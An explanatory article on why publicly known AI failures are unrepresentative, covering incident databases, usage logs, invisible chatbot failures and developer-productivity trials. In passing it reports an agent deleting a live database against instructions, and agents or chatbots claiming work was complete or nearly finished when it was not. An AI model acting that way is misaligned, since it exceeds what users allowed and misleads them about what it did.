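# Selection effects in how people discover and report AI system failures

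## How an AI failure becomes known, and where it can be lost

Most of what the public knows about errors by artificial intelligence (AI) systems comes from people who ran into an error, recognised it and told others, after which a journalist or database editor recorded it. Some kinds of error pass through these steps far more easily than others, so the publicly known cases are not a representative sample of all errors. This distortion is called a selection effect.

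Developers' pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real use, and methods for monitoring systems after release are still immature, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss what they will do later. Many failures therefore come to light only in use. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was handling 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to figures cited in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026). If one message in ten thousand got a bad reply, there would be 260,000 failures a day. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms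 that relies mostly on news stories, held 1,460 incidents in total by mid-2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Most bad replies harm nobody and would not belong in such a database, but the comparison suggests how small a share of failures enters the public record.

### Two everyday cases

For example, a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot, a system that replies to typed messages, and asks how much notice the lease requires. The chatbot answers thirty days, but the correct answer is sixty. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, with little human input in between. In a second example, a shopkeeper gives an agent a folder of 400 receipts to enter for the tax return. The agent enters one hotel bill twice, skips three faded receipts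 and reports the job complete.

Both are failures, meaning outputs or actions that do not do what the user needed or what the system was told to do. A failure counts whether or not anyone notices it, although in ordinary speech the word tends to mean something somebody complained about. The noticing rate is the share of failures that the user recognises as failures. The tenant may learn of the mistake only when the landlord objects. The shopkeeper may never learn of theirs, because the spreadsheet looks finished and checking it would mean redoing much of the work.

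The denominator is the total number of attempts among which failures were counted. A failure rate can't be calculated without it, because four bad entries could be 1% of 400 receipts or 50% of eight. For the chatbot, the denominator might be all the questions people asked about leases. For the agent, it could be receipts or jobs. The agent failed on 1% of receipts but 100% of jobs, because its only job came out wrong. Either unit works, as long as nobody compares a rate per receipt with a rate per job.

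People also judge these systems either by a quick test or through sustained use. A quick test consists of one or a few short prompts, such as asking the chatbot for the capital of Peru or handing the agent two clean receipts. Sustained use means working with the system over many turns, hours or days, on tasks whose results the user depends on. Examples are consulting the chatbot for weeks through a dispute with the landlord, or letting the agent keep the shop's books all year. These quick tests would probably have missed the misread lease and the skipped receipts.

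### Five steps and a formula

For a failure to reach a public record, five things have to happen. Someone attempts a task with the system, the system fails at it, someone notices, that person tells someone, and someone records what they heard. In symbols:

R = N × f × d × s × c

Here R is the number of failures on record, N is the number of attempts, and f is the failure rate, the share of attempts that fail. The share of failures that someone notices is d (the noticing rate, if only the user is looking). Then s is the share of noticed failures that people tell anyone about, and c is the share of those that someone records.

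Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so s is the share of *noticed* failures that people mention. This share may be quite high even when people mention hardly any of the failures that occur. With the factors defined this way, the intermediate counts cancel, so the formula holds whether or not the steps are independent. It goes wrong if the factors come from different populations, for example if someone multiplies a noticing rate measured among programmers by a telling rate measured among schoolchildren.

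The chance that a given failure ends up on record is d × s × c, so a single small factor makes it small. Small factors are plausible, since users gave no overt reaction to 79% of the failures that Potts and Sudhof identified in a large sample of ChatGPT conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues model the route into public databases as six filters whose biases multiply.

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents, opens with this case. Unlike the failure involving the shopkeeper's faded receipts, a missing database is hard to overlook and gives its owner a strong reason to talk about it.

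### A worked example with invented numbers

This table uses made-up numbers to compare two kinds of failure. The first is an absurd chatbot answer, such as one that dates the moon landing to 1869, which almost any reader will spot and some will share for fun. The second is a plausible error in a long report, such as a sales figure on page 31 taken from the wrong year.

| | Absurd chatbot answers | Plausible errors in long reports |
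|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Failure rate (f) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Failures | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Noticed (d) | 90%, leaving 900 | 10%, leaving 1,000 |
| Told to anyone (s) | 10%, leaving 90 | 1%, leaving 10 |
| Recorded (c) | 10%, leaving 9 | 10%, leaving 1 |

The plausible errors are ten times as common as the absurd answers but have one ninth as many records. Per attempt, they are a hundred times as frequent. An absurd answer is ninety times as likely to be recorded as a plausible error (0.9% versus 0.01%), entirely because of differences in how often people notice and report them.

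There are too few records, only 10 for 11,000 failures, and they are unrepresentative, since plausible errors make up 91% of the failures but 10% of the records. The first problem can occur without the second. If every failure had the same 1 in 1,100 chance of being recorded, there would still be only about ten records, but around nine of them would concern plausible errors, and a developer who read them would know what to fix first. With the actual records, the developer would fix the moon landing error first.

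Epidemiologists know both faults well. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated how many Americans fall ill from contaminated food, starting from laboratory-confirmed cases. An earlier paper with the same title lists the steps needed for a case to be counted: the sick person must seek care, someone must submit a specimen, a laboratory must test for the right organism and find it, and the result must reach the health authorities. Scallan Walter and colleagues multiplied the confirmed counts to correct for cases lost at these steps. The multiplier for *Listeria* was 1.7, because its invasive form is so severe that they assumed 90% of patients seek care. The multiplier for *Campylobacter* was 52.8. The confirmed counts were 72,218 *Campylobacter* infections a year and 779 *Listeria* infections, a ratio of about 93 to 1. After the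 correction, the ratio was nearly 2,900 to 1.

That correction was possible because surveys had recorded who sees a doctor for diarrhoea and what laboratories test for. There is nothing comparable for AI yet. Mengesha and colleagues find no validated method for monitoring AI systems after release.

The classic case of reasoning about missing observations comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald studied aircraft vulnerability using damage data from only the planes that came back. His memoranda, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), estimate the odds of surviving a hit. His colleague W. Allen Wallis later recalled the best-known inference, that if hits fall evenly over a plane, the parts with few holes on returning planes are the parts where a hit brings the plane down. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*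 confirms this much but finds very little evidence for the more dramatic details of the popular story.

Wald knew how many planes had set out, but readers of AI failure reports usually lack the equivalent total. Kumar and colleagues say that their registry has no such denominator and cannot yield failure rates. Even shares within the registry depend on who contributed. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm. That share rises to 31% without the website that supplied the most records, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

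Collections that draw on the news are skewed in the ways the invented example suggests. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method favours acute, legally visible and alarming events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' official filings, says that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

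### Why more reports of the same kind do not help

Recording more of the reported failures would not fix this. Suppose that, in the invented example, editors record every failure anyone tells them about, so that c rises from 10% to 100%. The records grow tenfold, to 90 and 10, but they still cover only 100 of the 11,000 failures, and nine tenths of them still concern absurd answers. Editors cannot recover the rest, because either nobody noticed those failures or nobody told the editors about them.

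A large biased sample also breeds false confidence. In early 2021 a survey that recruited through Facebook was collecting about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. By May it overstated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points, as Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) showed in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* by comparing it with official counts. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, missed by about 4 points. Bradley and colleagues write the error as a product of three terms:

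error = ρ × √((P − n)/n) × σ

P is the size of the population, n the number of respondents and σ the spread of the true answers. The large error comes from ρ, the correlation between a person's true answer and whether the survey recorded that person at all. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. With some 250 million adults and 250,000 respondents, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of roughly 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error. By April 2021 the giant survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of ten people, although its stated margin of error was tiny.

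For AI failures, the correlation to worry about is between the kind of failure and its chance of being recorded, and there is little reason to expect it to be as small as 0.01.

### When selection exaggerates failure

Selection can also make AI systems look worse than they are, partly because successes go unrecorded. In the invented example, the chatbot gave 999,000 answers that were not absurd, and none of them was recorded. Someone who sees only the nine records cannot tell whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 50%.

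When thousands of people share a screenshot of one ridiculous answer, the system can appear to fail constantly. The formula counts each failure once. To count mentions, multiply by the average number of mentions per recorded failure, which has no upper limit. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found 4,743 reports behind the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, with between one and 58 reports per incident. Careful editors merge duplicates (Kumar and colleagues folded 115 into other records), but most people see the reports one by one. Some records may not describe a failure at all, since the database's definition of an incident includes "alleged" harm.

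Trends are just as easy to misread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing pressures on the AI Incident Database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the stronger effect, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

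Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users in the United States sought support about it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two for 2024 to twelve for 2025. Over the same period, the estimated number of conversations with such failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the number in which they could have happened rose from 4 million to 12 million. On these estimates, the failure rate fell from about 60% to about 33%. The figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data on its own product to every chatbot, and the researchers calculated only a 59% probability that use grew while the failure rate fell. Still, someone relying on the database alone would probably have greatly overestimated the problem's growth, and would have missed almost all of these failures.

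## Which tasks people bring to AI systems

An AI system's failure rate in real use depends on both its ability and the tasks people give it. People mostly give it work they expect it to handle, so it can do better in use than on tasks someone else chose. People also don't discover failures that would occur only on tasks they never give it.

A few kinds of task account for a large share of what people ask AI systems to do. For its January *Economic Index* report on how people use AI, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with its AI system Claude on Claude.ai from one week of November 2025. The sample covered more than 3,000 kinds of work task, but ten of them accounted for 24% of the conversations, and fixing errors in software alone accounted for 6%. Users therefore have many more chances to run into a weakness in fixing software than a weakness at an uncommon task, even if Claude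 fails more often at the uncommon task.

The mix of tasks also varies by date and day of the week. In a June 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. In the January data, Claude judged that it had succeeded at 78% of requests for help with personal life management and 61% of requests about software development. If personal and work requests differ like this in general, the observed success rate will rise at weekends even when the model hasn't changed.

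### How a better model can look worse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. Its users have learned this, so nine in ten of the tasks they bring are easy. Then a new version raises the success rate on hard tasks to 60%, and users start bringing as many hard tasks as easy ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 90% |
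| Success on hard tasks | 30% | 60% |
| Score on a fixed test, half easy and half hard | 60% | 75% |
| Share of easy tasks in actual use | 90% | 50% |
| Success in actual use | 84% | 75% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one at everything, and its test score is 15 points higher. But failures in use rise from 160 to 250 per thousand attempts, so anyone counting complaints would probably conclude that the update had made the model worse.

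The whole drop comes from the change in tasks. If users had kept bringing the same mix of tasks, the success rate would have risen to 87%. It falls below the original 84% only when more than a fifth of tasks are hard. Users didn't make a mistake by bringing harder tasks, since the number of hard tasks completed per thousand attempts rose from 30 to 300.

### Performance on the questions people choose

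Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put the distinction into two formulas:

performance on a fixed test = Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

performance in use = Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question, f is the model (not the failure rate, as in the earlier formula) and f(x) is the model's answer. The function t equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In a fixed test, p(x) is the share of questions that are x, and it is the same for every model. In use, people decide what to ask, so the share becomes h(x|f), which can change when the model changes. A better model raises t on some questions but may also lead people to ask different ones.

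Their example compares two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, fails at single-variable calculus. A user tries the arithmetic-only model, sees its limits and asks it only arithmetic questions. The same user sees the second model succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and asks it all three kinds of question.

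If those three kinds of question come up equally often, the calculus model answers two thirds of the questions people bring it correctly, and the arithmetic-only model answers all of its questions correctly. On a fixed test with equal numbers of each kind, the calculus model would still score two thirds, but the arithmetic-only model would score one third. The stronger model therefore has the worse record in use, even though it does at least as well on every question.

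Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model matches or beats another on every question, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof allows any choice of questions, however poor, so it doesn't show how often people choose badly enough to cause a reversal. Even with a lower average, the user of the calculus model may be no worse off, because they get correct answers to advanced questions that the other model could not have provided. Whether those make up for the wrong answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily the user can spot one.

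### How people guess what else a system can do

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people judge from a few answers how it will do on the rest. Vafa and colleagues call this the human generalization function. Its input is what a person has seen of a model's answer to one question, and its output is that person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

To measure it, they ran an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from two standard test collections, whose 79 tasks range from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. People did not change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict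 which pairs would lead to a change and sampled those more heavily. The model predicted that people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

They then compared these estimated beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. For each question the score was

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not, and b is the estimated belief that it would. A higher α gives more weight to the questions that the model got wrong. Each α corresponds to a user with a particular threshold, who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) confident in it. For a user who needs 50% confidence, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best average score, 0.569 after scaling to run from 0 to 1. For a user who needs 99%, because mistakes are very costly, GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379. A much smaller model, Alpaca, had the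 best, at 0.392.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013, which is weak evidence for a ranking. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to the average probability people gave to a model failing on the questions it got wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at a little over 60%. They were poor at predicting the failures of every model, large or small. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and people made each judgement after seeing a single answer, so the ranking may not hold for current systems or for people who have used one for months.

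Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People therefore treat a failure at something humans find easy, or a success at something humans find hard, as strong evidence about the system's overall ability. This is often a mistake, since a model may fail at counting letters and still summarise a long document well. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. The user in the calculus example makes the same error.

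People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy on one task also affect what they expect from it on unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a different fixed accuracy on each task. Participants who believed the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate at the end of one task believed it was 3 to 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Within a task, they updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Their decisions to accept the AI's output depended more on these beliefs than on confidence in their own ability. A good experience with grammar checking can therefore lead a user to bring travel planning to the same system, which may be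 much less reliable at it.

People who choose tasks without knowing an AI system's weak spots may see more failures than a test predicts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI's abilities to a bridge on pylons, where long spans are dangerous. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, an inspector who averages them gets 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a test that samples each gap in a model's knowledge once gives too little weight to the wide gaps, where a randomly chosen task is more likely to land. In Gans's model, users who can see the gaps avoid them and do better than users who can't. Users' choice of tasks can therefore push observed success above or below a test score, depending on how well they know the system's weak spots.

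### Task length in Anthropic's usage data

Usage logs, the stored records of real conversations, show a large gap between chosen and assigned tasks. The research organisation METR tests AI models on a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person would need. For each model, it reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This was about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of Anthropic's November sample.

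Anthropic made a comparable estimate from the Claude.ai conversations and a million records from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude.

| | Task length at 50% success | Who chose the tasks | Could a user correct Claude along the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark | about 2 hours | METR | No |
| API records | 3.5 hours | Anthropic's customers | Not within a record |
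| Claude.ai conversations | about 19 hours (extrapolated) | Individual users | Yes |

In the API records, success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A straight line through the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined so slowly with task length that Anthropic had to extend the line to 19 hours to reach 50%. The 19-hour figure therefore reflects a shallow slope and does not mean that Claude completed half of a large set of 19-hour tasks.

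Anthropic offers two explanations for the longer times. The first is selection, meaning that users bring tasks they are more confident will work. People may skip a ten-hour task that looks hopeless and bring one that happens to suit Claude, in which case observed success overstates what the model could do on all ten-hour tasks. The second is step-by-step correction. In a conversation, a user can split a long job into parts, check each result and correct Claude when it goes wrong. If this explanation is right, users do get more done, but partly through their own effort.

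The API figure helps somewhat to separate selection from user correction. Each API record holds a single request and reply, so nobody can correct Claude within it, yet the 50% point is still longer than on METR's benchmark. Selection could explain that. The much larger jump from 3.5 hours on the API to 19 hours on Claude.ai is consistent with correction, but Claude.ai also has different users and tasks, so selection may contribute there too. The comparison with METR is loose because some API records capture one step in the middle of a longer session, whereas METR's tasks are complete.

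A more basic problem is that Claude graded its own success. It read each record, judged whether the task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken, so both quantities in the comparison are Claude's estimates. Anthropic checked the success grades against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, which it acknowledges were not representative, and describes its measures as directionally accurate rather than exact. A grader that sees only the conversation cannot tell if the code broke the next day. The conversation will often contain no complaint either, since users did not overtly react to most of the failures that Potts and Sudhof identified. If Claude misses more failures on long tasks, which are usually harder to check, the results will understate how much success declines with task length and overstate the length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

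Newer models have passed the two-hour figure. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just after the sample, reached about five hours on METR's tasks. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, and according to METR's February 2026 progress report, even an expanded set had too few tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. A fixed test avoids selection by users, but its designers have to keep choosing harder tasks.

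Usage data may not show such progress because, as Anthropic points out, users may respond to a better model by bringing harder versions of the same tasks, as in the invented example. Comparing models within the logs is no more reliable, because people use different models for different work. In its June data, Anthropic found that Opus, its more capable line of models, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but only 10% of conversations in its chat and office products. If Opus fails more often in the logs than a weaker model does, the only reason may be that people give it harder tasks.

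In the same data, users' opportunity to correct errors appears to vary a lot by product. When people produced a blog post or article, the median conversation in the chat and office products had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. As more work moves to agents, users will have fewer chances to correct errors as they arise, so the Claude.ai figure is a poor guide to how well agents do on long tasks.

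### When people hold back the tasks AI does best

People don't give AI the tasks they expect it to do badly, so usage logs leave those tasks out. In an experiment that sometimes forbids AI, people may instead leave out the tasks that AI does well, which biases the sample in the opposite direction.

METR (2026) encountered this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up experienced developers. An earlier trial, with data from February to June 2025, had found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, and that the developers had misjudged their own speed. The confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

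By then, between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Other developers declined to take part at all, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

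| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was missing the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks where AI was expected to help most. For example, if AI saves 5% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 40% on the other half, and all tasks are equally long, the average saving is 22.5%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the large saving, the average among the rest drops to about 17%. Random assignment cannot correct this bias, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

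The argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. The earlier trial gives reason to doubt this, but a reanalysis of the new data partly supports it. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted saving at least an hour, and 5% on the others. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest benefits, the estimated speedup rose from 6% in the full sample to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect and gave no confidence intervals, so the 20% is an illustration of how much selection might matter, not a corrected estimate.

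METR is now changing the design. It could give developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose, which would remove this kind of selection but take them away from their normal work. It could also run shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept the rules. A third option is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but give developers who dislike working without AI more reason to refuse to take part.

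### What a failure does to later attempts

A failure can also change which tasks people attempt next. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Depending on the group, the tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong, and the errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

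Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

Errors reduced use, but not by much. If the tool's success rate had carried over exactly, the chance of the reward would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average in the three groups. That is a drop of 20 cents from the first group to the last, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted their skill at it, but it fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that people update too little.

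The type of error mattered less than the researchers had expected. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result doesn't fit well with Dreyfuss and Raux's claim that failures at easy tasks are especially damaging. A questionnaire gave the claim limited support, as errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI significantly more than errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 5 cents, so they could have missed a smaller effect on use. The participants also watched somebody else's errors with little at stake, which is different from losing an afternoon's work.

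People who avoid something even modestly more often can be left with lasting false beliefs about it. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) described the hot stove effect, in which people repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. Someone who underrates an option stops trying it and never discovers the mistake, whereas someone who overrates it keeps trying it and finds out the truth. As a result, beliefs on the whole end up too negative.

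The effect can also occur when people try something less often instead of giving up completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner who tries something twice, with results that vary around a true average of zero. If the first two results average above zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. A start averaging +1 shrinks to about +0.17 on average, because ten further results dilute it, while a start averaging −1 shrinks only to about −0.67. If the results have a standard deviation of 1, the final average is −0.14 on average instead of zero, and 59% of learners end up with a negative view. This bias arises even though all the learners calculate their averages correctly, because they gather less evidence after a bad start.

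The problem is worse for AI than for a stove because AI systems keep changing. A lawyer who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 after it invented a court case has no experience of how later versions handle the same request. Gans calls this an abstention trap. In Gans's model, users learn only from the tasks they delegate and draw conclusions only about similar tasks. If an update improves the system at tasks very different from any they have tried, their behaviour does not change until they try one, and they may never do so.

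The complete trap assumes that experience with one task tells users nothing about distant ones, but Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs carry over between quite different tasks. A lawyer who is pleased with how the chatbot now edits letters may try it again for legal research. Generalising in this way leads people to use a system for tasks it cannot do, but it can also lead them to retry tasks they wrongly avoid. In Gans's model, users can escape in a similar way when the system improves at something close to what they already do, because a pleasant surprise there raises their expectations of neighbouring tasks.

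Many people keep using AI systems after serious errors, including users interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). One woman's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, repeatedly said it was almost finished, and then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot because it had helped her so much elsewhere in her life. However, interviews about AI use mostly reach people who still use it, and some groups leave more readily. In *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), a study of software developers, infrequent users were much more likely than frequent ones to abandon a tool quickly when it failed.

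Those departures also change the logs. Suppose that half of a system's users have tasks on which it fails 50% of the time, the other half have tasks on which it fails 10% of the time, and everyone makes the same number of attempts. The overall failure rate is 30%. If everyone in the first half stops using the system, the rate drops to 10% even though the system has not changed. The people who left may keep warning others about its failures for years, including any that the developer has since fixed.

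## Why users often do not notice that a system has failed

People often use AI systems for tasks they lack the knowledge or time to do themselves, which also makes it harder for them to see that a result is wrong. How often users notice failures therefore depends on the users as well as the system. Usage logs record only what users wrote, not what they noticed, so researchers study users' reactions instead. A failure is visible if the user openly reacts to it in the conversation, for example by correcting the system or complaining, and invisible otherwise, even if the user noticed it.

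### Failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

Potts and Sudhof counted both kinds in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without names. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations, removed immediate refusals, explicit material and attempts to break the chatbot's rules, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

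Model judges, which are language models that label or grade conversations, assessed each conversation in two steps. First, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) checked it for 63 signals, such as whether the chatbot contradicted itself or the user expressed frustration. Opus 4.6 then used a short summary of those signals, without the conversation itself, to decide whether a failure had occurred and whether the user had reacted to it.

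| | Conversations | Share of failed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |
| Any failure | 62,557 | 100% |

In the mixed conversations, the user reacted to some problems but not others. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that looks for complaints and corrections would catch only 12% of failures. It would presumably flag the mixed conversations too, raising the figure to 21% of failed conversations, but it would still miss some of the problems in the mixed ones.

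Three types of invisible failure were each more common than all visible failures together. The most common was the walkaway, in which the conversation stops with the problem unsolved. For example, someone asks how to fix a printer, gets generic steps unrelated to the error message, and stops replying. In a silent mismatch, the chatbot gives a competent answer to a different question. For example, a user who asks for comments on a cover letter gets a rewritten letter. In a confidence trap, the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. A student might ask for a source, receive an invented article with plausible authors and page numbers, and thank the chatbot for it. One conversation can fall under several types.

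Visibility also varied by subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and code that doesn't run is immediate evidence of a problem. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, which has no equivalent test.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A user who says nothing may still have noticed the failure. Someone who sees at once that an answer is useless may close the window, try a search engine or start a new conversation with a better question. Others find out later, like the tenant who learns the correct notice period from the landlord. The definition that Potts and Sudhof gave the judge covers all of these cases, since it calls a failure invisible if the user "did not catch it or react to it". If the labels are right, the user therefore noticed nothing in at most 79% of failed conversations. The distinction does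 not affect a developer's count of complaints, because users who notice a failure and leave don't complain either.

Many users also had no real opportunity to react. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, compared with 79% overall. These percentages suggest that single-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, although Potts and Sudhof argue that they do not. A user who writes only once cannot respond to the answer, so nearly all failures in these conversations must be invisible. For the overall figure to reach 79%, about 58% of failed conversations must have had a single user message, and these would supply nearly three quarters of the invisible failures.

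The 50% figure is a better guide to whether users notice failures, because these users wrote again. It is still high, and it includes people who saw a problem and chose to ignore it.

The labels are uncertain. Two judges agreed on 94% of conversations when they worked from the signal summaries, but on 86% when they read the conversations directly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.84 to 0.62 overall and from 0.81 to 0.16 for the walkaway. The judges probably agreed so well on the summaries because both were reading the same simplified account, which could still be wrong. Potts and Sudhof reviewed samples by hand while devising their categories, but they point out that a person may need to do extensive research to review a single conversation thoroughly.

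Labelling errors also tend to inflate the share of failures counted as invisible. If a judge mistakes a good answer for a failure, the user had no reason to complain, so the answer is counted as an invisible failure. This bias is small unless such mistakes are very common. If a quarter of the failures counted as invisible were actually good answers, the true share would be about 74%.

### The same questions with newer models

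The chatbots in WildChat are now well out of date, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the prompts from 2,000 of its single-message conversations. The original answers had failed in 41.7% of cases, and the newer models failed in under 10%. Most of the newer models' failures were still invisible, and the walkaway, silent mismatch and confidence trap were still the most common types.

The fall in failures is good evidence of progress, but the design made it almost inevitable that invisible failures would persist, because the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers and could not react to them. The grading was also less independent than before. Opus 4.6 was far more capable than the WildChat chatbots, but here it graded its own answers and those of similar models, so it may have missed the kinds of errors it makes itself.

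The signals also give a little evidence that the remaining failures are harder to notice. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of the original chatbot, answers that wandered off topic fell from 74 to none. Answers that relied on an unstated assumption fell only from 316 to 199, and answers with unrequested extra material rose from 344 to 558. Users can easily spot an off-topic answer, but an unstated assumption is much harder to see. If this pattern is general, the share of failures that users notice could fall as models improve, even as the total number of unnoticed failures falls.

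### Skilled users have more visible failures

Users differ greatly in how often they object. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled about 1,000 WildChat conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the user's skill with AI in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. The main analysis excluded two groups of conversations, one built on a viral template for image prompts and the other apparently from a bot in a game's chat group. Of the remaining 20,969 conversations, 33% had a failure. The rate in their earlier sample was 63%, so neither figure is a general failure rate for chatbots. The newer sample covers later models, and the older models handled the image template badly.

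Conversations with highly skilled users had failures 64% of the time, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least skilled users the figures were 24% and 12%. Multiplying them gives the number of conversations of each kind per hundred:

| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64 | 24 |
| Visible failure | 38 | 3 |
| Mixed | 12 | fewer than 1 |
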